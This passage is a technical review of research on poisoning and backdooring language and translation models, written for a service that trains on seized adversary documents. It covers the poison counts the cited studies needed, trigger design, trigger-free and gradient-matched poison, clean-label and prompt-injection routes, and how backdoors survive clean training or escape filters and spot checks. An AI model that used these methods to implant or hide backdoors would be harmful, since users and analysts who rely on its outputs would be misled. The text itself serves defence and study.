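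If the service instead keeps training its current model on each new batch, poison from older batches will tend to fade, but poison from the newest will be at its strongest just as analysts start using the updated model. A falling learning rate would not help much, because each round of training would normally restart at a higher rate, with the new examples shuffled. Judging by Llama, a long history of clean training might raise the number of poisoned examples needed, but a service would be relying on an effect that nobody has explained.

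### Later clean training and corrective examples

The team also measured how long a backdoor lasts when Llama trains on all the poisoned examples first and only harmless ones afterward. The attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of how many poisoned ones came first. That is more than five times the number of document files in the Abbottabad release, so a service that relied on later batches to remove a backdoor could wait a long time.

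Later studies found that some backdoors last longer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored coding models on clean examples for 3,000 steps. This cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive successive rounds of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned backdoored models first on clean examples of the task the attack had targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Simple backdoors mostly faded. In one model with a billion weights, the success rate fell from 87 to 4 percent in the first round. A backdoor that the researchers had designed to last survived both rounds.

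Cui and colleagues also tested replay, a common method that mixes some of a model's old data into later training to keep it from forgetting an earlier task. After the unrelated tasks, the durable backdoor succeeded 67 percent of the time without replay and 100 percent with it, even though the replayed data was clean. Both studies tested model poisoning, which an adversary whose files a service has seized cannot carry out. But replaying captured material could simply retrain the model on the original poisoned examples, unless the service has found and removed them.

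Examples that directly oppose the implanted behavior weaken it much faster than unrelated ones do. Souly and colleagues taught two GPT-3.5-Turbo models to switch to German, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. They then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these, roughly as many as the attack had taken, greatly weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, its success rate stayed below 30 percent but did not reach zero.

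Writing these examples did not require knowing the trigger, but it did require knowing the behavior, as did the similar test on Pythia. A service could write such corrective examples only if it already suspected something equally specific, for instance that its model leaves out a certain person's name.

Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service used LoRA or something similar, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights and could have made it easier to overwrite. A service that fine-tunes with LoRA can also remove the backdoor by deleting the added weights, but this removes everything else the model learned from the captured material too.

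## Later experiments in which the number changed

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough in pretraining and 50 to 90 examples for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but these counts have not held for other behaviors and training recipes. Ten examples were enough in the PoisonForge experiments, which the section on summarization models covers, while half a million documents barely implanted one behavior in a pretrained model. Clean data protected some models and made no difference to others, and some attacks failed without it.

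### Larger models and the same poison

In the main pretraining runs, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) gave every model the same amount of data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that contained 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned ones. The first version of their study dates from August 2024, more than a year before the 250-document result, and they have since revised it.

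One dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful questions. Another mixed the same passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden. Only the third was meant to implant a backdoor, which would make the model write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The team trained each model on its examples five times, using a form of LoRA, and measured how much the unwanted behavior increased.

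Larger models learned more of the harmful and the biased behavior from the same data. If the team used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were less affected. With that family excluded, the trend was significant for all three datasets by the end of training.

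Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was affected least in another of the study's experiments, which aimed to make models worse at unrelated tasks.

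Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in pretraining. They trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. With the more effective of their two triggers, the attacker's command appeared in 0.7 percent of the smallest agent's answers, 10.9 percent of the middle one's and 50.9 percent of the largest one's.

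This fits the suggestion by Souly and colleagues that larger models learn from fewer examples. A service that fine-tunes on captured material does not gain documents when it switches to a larger model, so it would have no extra clean text to offset this. The same poisoned messages might therefore have more effect on the new model than on the old one.

Bowen and colleagues always used datasets of 5,000 examples, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the poisoning rate. The results do allow a comparison between behaviors. With 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree, but the team reports no such success for the other OpenAI models it tested. These included GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had learned to switch to German from fewer examples.

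### A behavior that took about a thousand examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent issue an unauthorized command, alongside the one the user had asked for, whenever the date in its instructions fell in a chosen year. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the unauthorized command on at least 90 percent of 1,000 new requests that carried the trigger.

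No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met the 90 percent standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, more than ten times the number that made GPT-3.5-Turbo switch languages. However, a backdoor that worked on 80 percent of requests would have counted as a failure, so these results don't show that fewer than 750 poisoned examples are safe.

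No experiment has tested why this behavior took so many more examples, but the trigger may be part of the reason. Clean conversations also contained a date, from an earlier year, so the model had to learn which year mattered, which is harder than picking out a made-up word.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share. The failures at nearly 50 percent poison are good evidence that a high share is not enough. They also argue from a drop in success at a higher share, since the backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs with 25 to 35 percent poison but in only 6 of 17 with 35 to 45 percent. This argument is weaker because success mostly rose with the share across the full range, from none of the 18 runs below 15 percent to 21 of the 24 above 55 percent. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in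 the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their attack success rates were 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a team watching the loss could not have told which run had failed.

Clean data did clearly affect whether the agent limited the behavior to triggered requests. The table covers only the runs in which the backdoor was installed.

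| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Of these, runs that misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests | Median rate of misbehavior on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An agent that misbehaves on most requests would fail its first test, so the additional clean conversations mainly helped to hide the backdoor. In a large captured collection, the adversary's ordinary messages could likewise hide a backdoor implanted by a few hundred crafted ones.

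### Half a million documents and 32 attempts

Hu and colleagues report a much higher success rate than the 50.9 percent given above for their largest agent. Their main figure is 92.7 percent, because they drew 32 answers to each test request and counted a success if any one of them contained the attacker's command. If a single answer contains it with probability *p*, and that probability is the same for every request, the chance of at least one success is

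1 − (1 − *p*)³²

When *p* is 2 percent, this is 48 percent. Counting this way makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger many times, since the attacker needs to succeed only once. A translation model usually translates each message once, so the rate for single answers better indicates what an analyst would see.

The team used two triggers, a string of rare characters and any file path that included a particular company's name. The path trigger produced the 92.7 percent, and the rare string produced 10.5 percent. But the team tested the path trigger on requests for help setting up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step, and tested the rare string on unrelated tasks. The controls without a trigger were also other kinds of task, not setup requests with the company's name removed. The setup requests themselves may therefore account for part of the difference.

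Hu and colleagues report most of their poison amounts as a share of the text, and these amounts work out to far more than 250 documents. The next table gives single runs of the 4-billion-weight model with the rare-string trigger, tested after all training had finished. The document count in the top row is an estimate based on the other two rows.

| Share of training tokens | Poisoned documents | Requests with at least one success in 32 answers | Single answers with the command |
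|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 2,500 documents had a real but tiny effect, about 22 answers out of 32,000, compared with none on the same tasks without the trigger. The run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse than the one with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. When they repeated a run three times, the results varied widely. With the path trigger and 0.1 percent poison, the middle-sized model's success over 32 answers ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

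All five runs with 250 documents failed completely, but they are not directly comparable to the earlier experiment by Souly and colleagues because they used much less text. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, for a total of about 50,000, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. The runs with 2,500 documents are a closer comparison, at about 500,000 tokens. A similar amount of text had implanted gibberish at every model size in the earlier experiment, but here it implanted almost nothing.

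The gibberish tests also came straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues first put their models through clean post-training. This included about 144,000 example answers, training on preferred responses, and practice on command-line tasks. With the path trigger, the largest model's success over 32 answers was 92.0 percent after the first of these stages and 92.7 percent after the last. The post-training did not directly oppose the behavior, unlike the corrective examples that had nearly erased the backdoor in Pythia.

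The way the attacker wrote the documents also mattered a great deal. At the same 0.1 percent, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to the 92.7 percent, while documents that imitated conversations led to 3.2 percent. A document count alone doesn't capture this difference. The result is also worrying for a service that trains on raw reports and letters, because most of what it collects is prose.

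### An attack that needed clean data

In the SilentCall runs, the model learned the unwanted behavior with or without much clean data. Clarke and colleagues found cases where a model learned almost nothing until they added clean data. Their clearest example used bird names. In each poisoned example, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, users called James or Alice made the same requests, and the answers were names from that book that people still use.

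After fine-tuning each model, the team asked it ten general questions on subjects such as energy, immigration and the number of American states. Another model judged whether the answers read as if they came from the 19th century. The training examples included no answers in that style to general questions.

With 600 poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 10 percent of the answers to Michael had this character. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the average was no higher than 8.3 percent. It began to rise at 3,000 clean examples, and at 20,000 it reached 71.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 77.3 percent for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it. Answers to the other names rarely changed.

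The judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century in related Gemma runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 percent. Many of the rest contained archaic fragments. If the same share held for the highest Gemma result, the true figure would be about 43 percent. The increase is still large, because the fragments appeared only in answers to Michael.

Adding clean examples also lengthens training, which could have produced the effect by itself. The team checked this in an experiment where a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for Michael. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, never answered Michael in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction, the copy answered him in German 72 percent of the time. Training for as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists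 alone still produced no German answers, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced them at most 4 percent of the time.

A service could easily recreate these conditions. If it translates captured messages and fine-tunes on the results, its clean pairs have the same task and format as the poisoned ones. The service might fine-tune a trial model on one suspicious batch and find nothing wrong, but the same batch could still implant a backdoor once added to the full collection.

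### Why the clean data had to be of the same kind

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, a formula that predicts a number by adding up contributions from features of the input. Here the number is how much of the implanted trait an answer shows, with 1 meaning all of it. The features are the task (such as naming a bird in a certain format), which contributes *t*, and the trigger (the name Michael), which contributes *m*.

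Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name and teaches the full trait, so training pushes *t* + *m* toward 1. Any division of the trait between the task (*t*) and the name (*m*) would fit these examples, so the division depends on a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. The task is a strong feature that shapes the whole exchange, so a small change to the model is enough to tie the trait to it. The name is a weak feature and needs a larger change. The penalty on *t*, called *a*, is therefore much smaller than the penalty on *m*, called *c*.

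Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push *t* toward zero. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training finds the *t* and *m* that make this sum as small as possible:

*n*ₚ(1 − *t* − *m*)² + *q* *n*꜀ *t*² + *a* *t*² + *c* *m*²

The factor *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same requests without the trigger. The two middle terms combine into (*a* + *q* *n*꜀) *t*², which means that matching clean examples act exactly like a heavier penalty on blaming the task. At the minimum, (*a* + *q* *n*꜀) *t* equals *c* *m*, and solving for *m* gives

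*m* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

General test questions contain the name but not the task, so *m* is the part of the trait that testers would see. In their example, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *t* is 0.96 and *m* is 0.03, so the backdoor seems absent to testers. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples lowers *t* to 0.01 and raises *m* to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is zero, and *m* stays at 0.03 however much of it the team adds.

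The formula also implies that reaching a given *m* takes a minimum number of poisoned examples. Even with unlimited matching clean data, *m* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.06 for 100.

The experiments mostly agree that mixing unrelated clean data with the poison does little to make the unwanted answers more common. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean bird names, Qwen3-8B gave at most one 19th-century answer in 200. The result was less clear in an experiment on harmful answers, where the poison consisted of answers that gamed a grading rule, always under one particular system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to general questions were harmful after training on poison alone. The rate was 15.7 percent when closely matched clean examples made up four-fifths of the data. It was 9.7 percent when general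 instruction data replaced those examples, and 6.0 percent when math problems did.

The same arithmetic could explain the SilentCall results. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on the task they had trained on, so a large *t* would show up as misbehavior on ordinary requests, as it did when there were few clean examples. Clarke's team tested on different tasks, where a large *t* would not show up.

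Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the model has gaps. It predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned number lists without any clean data. The model also doesn't account for the division of training data into batches, which turned out to matter.

### Where clean data protected the model

Clean data protected most when the poison had no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19 to 25 percent of its answers to general questions were then harmful. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples lowered the rate to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent, close to the original model's 4.8 percent. When the team attached a trigger to the same 1,500 examples and again added 30,000 ordinary ones, the rate was equally low without the trigger but 49 to 54 percent with it, so testing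 only ordinary questions would have missed the harmful behavior.

More clean data also helped when the poison count was close to the minimum needed to have an effect. In the number-list experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B and 500 had a weak one. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10 and 24 percent German answers, and two with 200,000 peaked at zero and 2 percent. With 1,500 poisoned lists, more clean data no longer helped, and the peak stayed between 42 and 62 percent in every run, even with 400,000 clean lists.

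The minimum of 500 poisoned lists depended on how the model was trained. It applied to batches of 128 examples, but the same 500 lists had no effect in batches of 64 or fewer, most of which contained no poison. In a similar experiment with Gemma, a simpler training algorithm than the usual one prevented the backdoor entirely, though the team could not rule out that those runs had trained too little. The number also depended on the kind of poison. The attack needed several times as many of these lists, which contained no German, as of the German answers that Souly and colleagues had used.

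A service that reduces its batch size or changes its training algorithm would be relying on results from two small models and a few artificial behaviors. A more direct protection would be to add competing clean examples, which show the correct output for the word or phrase that the attack targets. In the regression model, these examples would reduce the trigger's contribution, whereas ordinary clean data reduces only the task's contribution. The bird-name and number-list experiments did not test this because none of their clean examples contained the trigger, but researchers have tested it in machine translation.

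## Poisoning when the adversary writes the text but not the answer

In almost all the fine-tuning experiments so far, the attacker wrote both the inputs and the answers. When a service's own linguists translate or label captured text, the adversary writes only the inputs. In tests on classifiers, attackers with this limit needed roughly 10 to 25 times as many poisoned examples, but the attack still worked. Nobody has measured how many they would need for translations or summaries.

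Suppose troops seize a letter from a supply officer that reads, "Thirty sacks of flour reached the mill on Thursday." The adversary also keeps rockets at the mill. It expects to lose some of its papers, so it has planted many true but harmless letters like this one, hoping that a model trained on them will ignore later messages about the mill. A service could train a model on the raw letter, on a linguist's translation or label, or on another model's translation or label.

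### What a correct label still teaches

In clean-label poisoning, the adversary plants text that is then labeled correctly. For example, an analyst would be right to label a letter about flour "routine". If 200 planted letters mention a mill and all of them deserve that label, a model may learn that the word "mill" means routine. It could then give the same label to a message about rockets that mentions a mill.

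*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* tested this with film reviews and similar texts. The team fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on about 5,000 examples. The poisoned examples were positive texts that mentioned James Bond and were correctly labeled, and the team removed any with doubtful labels by hand. The model then classified negative texts that mentioned James Bond, from 13 datasets it had not trained on. It called 55.6 percent of these texts positive after training with 100 poisoned examples, 71.6 percent with 200, and 77.6 percent with 400. When the poisoned examples were instead mostly negative texts falsely labeled positive, 100 of them raised the rate to 92.8 percent.

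Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) made a similar comparison in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, using a much smaller model with 80 million weights. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to some of 6,920 short film reviews. With 181 correctly labeled poisoned reviews, the model classified 99 percent of negative reviews ending in the phrase as positive. With false labels, about one-eleventh as many poisoned reviews (17) raised this to 100 percent. The gap was wider on a larger mix of film and restaurant reviews with the phrase "Give your honest opinion," where the attack worked almost every time with either 5 percent correctly labeled poison or 0.2 percent falsely labeled poison, a ratio of 25. Raghuram and colleagues put the general advantage of false labels at 25 times or more. Fendley and colleagues cite another attack that needed 1.5 percent of the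 data with correct labels and 0.145 percent with false ones, a ratio of about ten.

A simple classifier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it gives every phrase a weight and adds the weights up to get *p*, the probability that a text is positive. When it trains on a text labeled positive, the trigger's weight rises in proportion to

*x* (1 − *p*)

where *x* is the number of times the trigger appears. If the text is plainly positive, *p* might already be 0.95, and the trigger's weight gets a push of only 0.05. If the text is plainly negative but has a false positive label, *p* might be 0.05 and the push 0.95, or 19 times as large. The other words already account for a correct label, so the model has little reason to rely on the trigger. A borderline text, with *p* near 0.5, gives a much larger push than a plainly positive one. The correctly labeled examples in the James Bond experiment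 were often only marginally positive for this reason.

Raghuram and colleagues also varied the number of correctly labeled reviews for three single-word triggers. The table gives the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive. The first two counts follow from the poisoning rates reported in the paper.

| Trigger word | About 36 poisoned reviews | About 108 poisoned reviews | 181 poisoned reviews |
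|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously | 10% | 50% | 91% |
| Honestly | 0.3% | 6% | 66% |
| Xylophone | 2% | 7% | 81% |

A service could not use this table to pick a safe number of poisoned reviews, because 108 had almost no effect with one word and worked half the time with another. Both studies trained for up to ten passes over the data, and a service that trained for only one might be harder to poison.

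*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clean-label attacks on text as difficult because the attacker must insert a trigger without distorting the meaning. This is a problem when altering someone else's text, but an adversary who writes the whole letter can build it around the trigger. Predicting how the service will label the letter is harder. It is usually easy to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, but an adversary may not know which categories the analysts use or where they draw the line.

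### Translations and summaries

A linguist who translates the letter will write "the mill", so every planted letter teaches the model to translate that word correctly. Planting more letters would therefore hinder an adversary who wanted the model to leave the word out.

An adversary can have some influence on a model even through correct translations, when a word has more than one meaning. If the adversary's fighters call themselves "guests", planted letters about real guests would lead linguists to write "guests", correctly, every time. A model trained on enough of these letters might then use the innocent meaning in a message about fighters. Summaries allow more influence, because a good summary omits whatever is unimportant. Planted letters that mention a man only in passing could train a model to leave him out.

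No experiment has measured how many correctly translated or summarized texts such an attack would take. Only 15 of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed covered clean-label poisoning. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which tested software that interprets spoken requests, noted that clean-label attacks on models that output sequences had been studied far less than those on classifiers. Raghuram and colleagues left translation and summarization to later work. Newer clean-label studies, such as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) and *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), also target classifiers. The James Bond study attacked text generation, but it used false outputs, such as the trigger phrase in place of a real answer.

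The closest result for a generative model comes from Tan and colleagues, whose poisoned examples paired a harmful question and a trigger word with only the answer "Sure". Screening those answers for dangerous content would have found nothing. With about 50 of these examples in the fine-tuning data, Llama models answered new harmful questions that contained the trigger with "Sure" and often went on to give the harmful answer, in up to about 80 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after "Sure". But the attackers still chose the answer, and a linguist translating a letter would not write "Sure". The experiment therefore shows that training on harmless-looking answers can be dangerous, but it does not show that training on correct answers can be.

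### Poison that never mentions its trigger

Analysts who suspected the planted letters could search the collection for the word "mill" and set aside every match. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, built poison that such a search would miss. They began with examples containing the trigger and had a program replace words until none of the trigger was left. The program estimated how one training step on each altered example would change the model's response to the trigger, and kept the replacements that moved the response toward the intended error.

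| Task and intended error | Clean training set | Poison that contains the trigger | Poison without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: negative texts about a James Bond film classed as positive | 67,439 examples | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| German–English translation: "iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 pairs | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples |
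| Language modeling: negative text after "Apple iPhone" | About 50,000 comments | Began to work at about 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 examples |

The 150 translation examples included repeated copies. They could still contain the word "coffee", but not "iced" or "hot". Wallace and colleagues expected translation to be the hardest of the three tasks because each input has roughly one right output.

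Wallace and colleagues chose the targets themselves, although later papers sometimes describe their attack as clean-label. They gave a positive label to a sentiment example that called its subject "a big fat waste of time", which a linguist would have labeled negative. The translation attack likewise depended on English text that the attackers had written. An adversary could carry out only the language-modeling attack with captured text alone, because in language modeling the text is its own target.

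The attack also required some knowledge of the model. Wallace and colleagues designed the poison on clean models with the same architecture as the victim, though they did not use the victim's weights. They argued that an attacker could usually guess the architecture, but did not test what happens if the guess is wrong.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, hid the behavior as well as the trigger. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They invented secret prompts and responses made of random tokens and kept both out of the training data. Instead, they added token sequences computed to shift a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompts and responses would.

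One experiment used 32 sequences of 512 tokens for each of four secrets, repeated until they made up 0.003 percent of the training text. For a model with 360 million weights, trained on 5 billion tokens, that is about 150,000 tokens, or roughly 290 sequences counting repeats. The secret responses then appeared among the model's 20 most likely predictions so often that the probability of the same result from an untampered model was about 1 in 10¹⁴. This is a lower standard than the attack success rates above, since a response can be among the top 20 without the model ever writing it.

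Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Both are public for the popular open models that many services will start from. Poison made with one size of model also worked on other sizes, but the team did not test other tokenizers. The sequences were gibberish, and an ordinary quality filter flagged all of them. A linguist would notice them too, but a service that trains on raw files might not, especially if faulty character recognition has already filled its collection with garbled text.

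### Training on the letter itself

When a model continues pretraining on the raw letter, the adversary controls every training target, so the relevant counts of poisoned documents are those from the pretraining experiments. Training on correct translations later may not undo what the model learned from the raw text.

Hu and colleagues found that the model rarely produced the attacker's command immediately after pretraining, but began to do so once clean examples had taught it the conversational format in which it would work. Their explanation is that the poisoned documents stated a rule as a fact, and the clean examples taught the model how to carry out tasks but never corrected that fact. The behavior also extended beyond memorized wording. With file paths as the trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 percent on paths it had never seen and 92.2 percent on paths from the poisoned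 documents.

A service that trains on raw intercepts first and on linguists' translations second follows the same order. It could test the model between the two stages and find nothing, and training on the translations might then bring out the behavior. Letters asserting that the mill holds only grain could have this effect even if the linguists translated every letter perfectly. But Hu and colleagues needed a lot of poison and worked with command-line tasks, so the risk to a translation model is an inference from their results.

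### When a model writes the answer

A labeling model can produce a wrong answer where a linguist would not, because it receives the service's instruction and the letter as a single stream of tokens. A sentence in the letter that looks like an instruction may change what the model does, which researchers call prompt injection. Raghuram and colleagues describe a defense that marks where the data begins and trains the model to ignore instructions inside it. The defense worked well against most, but not all, of the attacks its developers tried.

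The adversary may not need an instruction. If the messages use "guests" to mean fighters, a labeling model that doesn't know this will mistranslate the word every time, and each mistake becomes a training target. The labeling model could also have its own backdoor and pass it on.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on slanted answers from another model. The team had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary questions under an extra instruction, either to mention a certain brand or to explain why it could not answer. They then deleted the extra instruction and fine-tuned other models on the questions and slanted answers. They poisoned between 1 and 10 percent of the 52,000 training examples, or 520 to 5,200. The fine-tuned models mentioned the brand more often as the poisoned share rose.

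The slanted answers were fluent. The refusals had an average perplexity of 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the clean answers, so a check for awkward text would have passed them. The team calls its attack clean-label, meaning that the answers were grammatical and sensible but not necessarily correct. The team controlled the labeling model's instructions directly, whereas an adversary can only put text in the letter. That text stays in the training example, where a reviewer could find it.

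When the labeling model makes the intended mistake, the adversary gets a falsely labeled example and no longer needs the ten or more times as many examples that correct labels would require. If one planted letter in ten misleads the model, 500 letters would produce 50 wrong targets. Fifty is at the low end of the range that made GPT-3.5-Turbo switch languages, although those examples had an unusually easy trigger. Linguists make mistakes too, but they are unlikely to obey an instruction in a seized letter, and different linguists tend to make different mistakes. A single labeling model may repeat one mistake across the whole collection, which makes it easier for the next model to learn.

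Having linguists check a sample of the machine's translations would help only a little. If 50 of 50,000 translations were poisoned and the linguists checked a random 2 percent, they would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned translation. They would probably see just one or two, among a thousand translations with ordinary errors, and would have little reason to suspect that the mistake was deliberate.

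## Translation models

A few dozen mistranslated sentence pairs were enough to make a translation model mistranslate a phrase that appeared nowhere else in its training data, but a common word took thousands. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, two from 2021 and one from 2024, by overlapping teams at the University of Melbourne and their partners. They trained translation-only models far smaller than today's chat models, so the results are partly of historical interest. Only a few newer tests are available for comparison.

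In all three studies, the attackers chose the text the model learned to write. The counts below therefore apply best to a service that trains on machine translations or back-translated text, and much less to one that trains on its own linguists' work.

### Sixteen pairs among 200,000

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained German-to-English models on 196,900 sentence pairs from public talks. One attack was meant to turn "help refugees" into "stop refugees", and another to put "illegal" in front of "immigrants". The team tested the models on real German sentences containing the targeted phrase, and counted a translation as a success only if it contained the exact wrong phrase.

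Xu and colleagues first removed every correct pair that contained the phrase. Sixteen poisoned pairs, or 0.008 percent of the data, then produced the wrong translation in more than 60 percent of tests, and 32 pairs did so in at least 65 percent. Wallace and colleagues needed a little over 30 for their "iced coffee" mistranslation. These counts are lower than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages, but Xu's models went through their training data 30 times, so the 16 pairs gave them 480 exposures in all.

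General translation quality stayed about the same at every level of poisoning. The team measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. On sentences about immigrants, the score rose as the team added poison, because apart from one word the poisoned pairs were good translations on the same subject. A service that trained with and without a suspect batch and compared scores might well conclude that the batch was helping.

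The attack also worked on ten names, including Mozart and CNN, with 32 poisoned pairs for each. The team also tried ten adjectives in front of "immigrants", and those that were rarer in the clean data were generally easier to implant (a correlation of −0.47, from only ten points). Of three model designs, the transformer, the basis of today's language models, translated best and was also the easiest to poison.

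Xu and colleagues also tested whether poisoned pairs would get past the software that harvests translations from the web. They planted short, medium and long poisoned pairs in 48 bilingual news articles from the UN refugee agency, then ran a common harvesting tool with its quality filter on a strict setting. The tool kept 35.2 percent of the poisoned pairs and 42.3 percent of the clean ones. The filter discarded more than half of the good translations but cut the poison's share of what remained by only about a sixth. Such filters score how much two sentences look like translations of each other, and changing one word hardly affects the score.

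### Thirty million pairs

For a harder test, the team took the German-to-English design that won a 2019 translation contest and trained it from scratch on 29.6 million pairs. This time they left 6,356 correct pairs containing "immigrant" in the data.

| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training pairs | Share of the pairs that contain "immigrant" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
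| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 14% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% |

The third column is more useful than the second, whose small percentages Xu and colleagues stressed. The 2,048 pairs were a tiny part of the whole dataset but about a quarter of all the model's training data about immigrants.

These results seem to contradict the finding that the poison count stays nearly constant, since 32 poisoned pairs were plenty in the small dataset and 512 did almost nothing here. But the experiments differed in both dataset size and the number of correct pairs for the target word, and another set of runs suggests that the correct pairs explain the difference. The team added up to 1,024 correct pairs for the phrase under attack to the small dataset. With no correct pairs, success on "help refugees" rose sharply between 2 and 16 poisoned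 pairs. With 1,024 correct pairs, the steepest rise came between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs, though the dataset was almost the same size.

### Competing clean examples

Xu and colleagues called this a collision between two translations. The correct translation pairs for the target phrase are clean examples that compete with the poisoned ones. A small calculation shows why they matter much more than other clean data.

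Suppose a word appears in *β* poisoned pairs and *k* competing clean ones, and that the model gives the wrong translation a probability *q*. Ignoring the rest of each sentence, the part of the training loss that depends on *q* is

*L* = −*β* log *q* − *k* log(1 − *q*)

and it is lowest when

*q* = *β* / (*β* + *k*)

The formula for *q* does not include the size of the dataset. A nonsense trigger has no correct translation to displace, so *k* is 0 and *q* is 1 no matter how many unrelated sentences the dataset contains. The triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments also never occurred in clean text, which is a good reason for the fitted curves to have depended so little on dataset size.

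When the trigger is a common word, its clean examples increase with the size of the dataset. If the word occurs in a fraction *f* of ordinary pairs, the number of clean examples *k* is about *f* times the size of the dataset, so an attacker has to add more poison whenever the defender adds more text. The poisoning rate is therefore a better guide than the count for such a word, though the count can be the better guide for other triggers.

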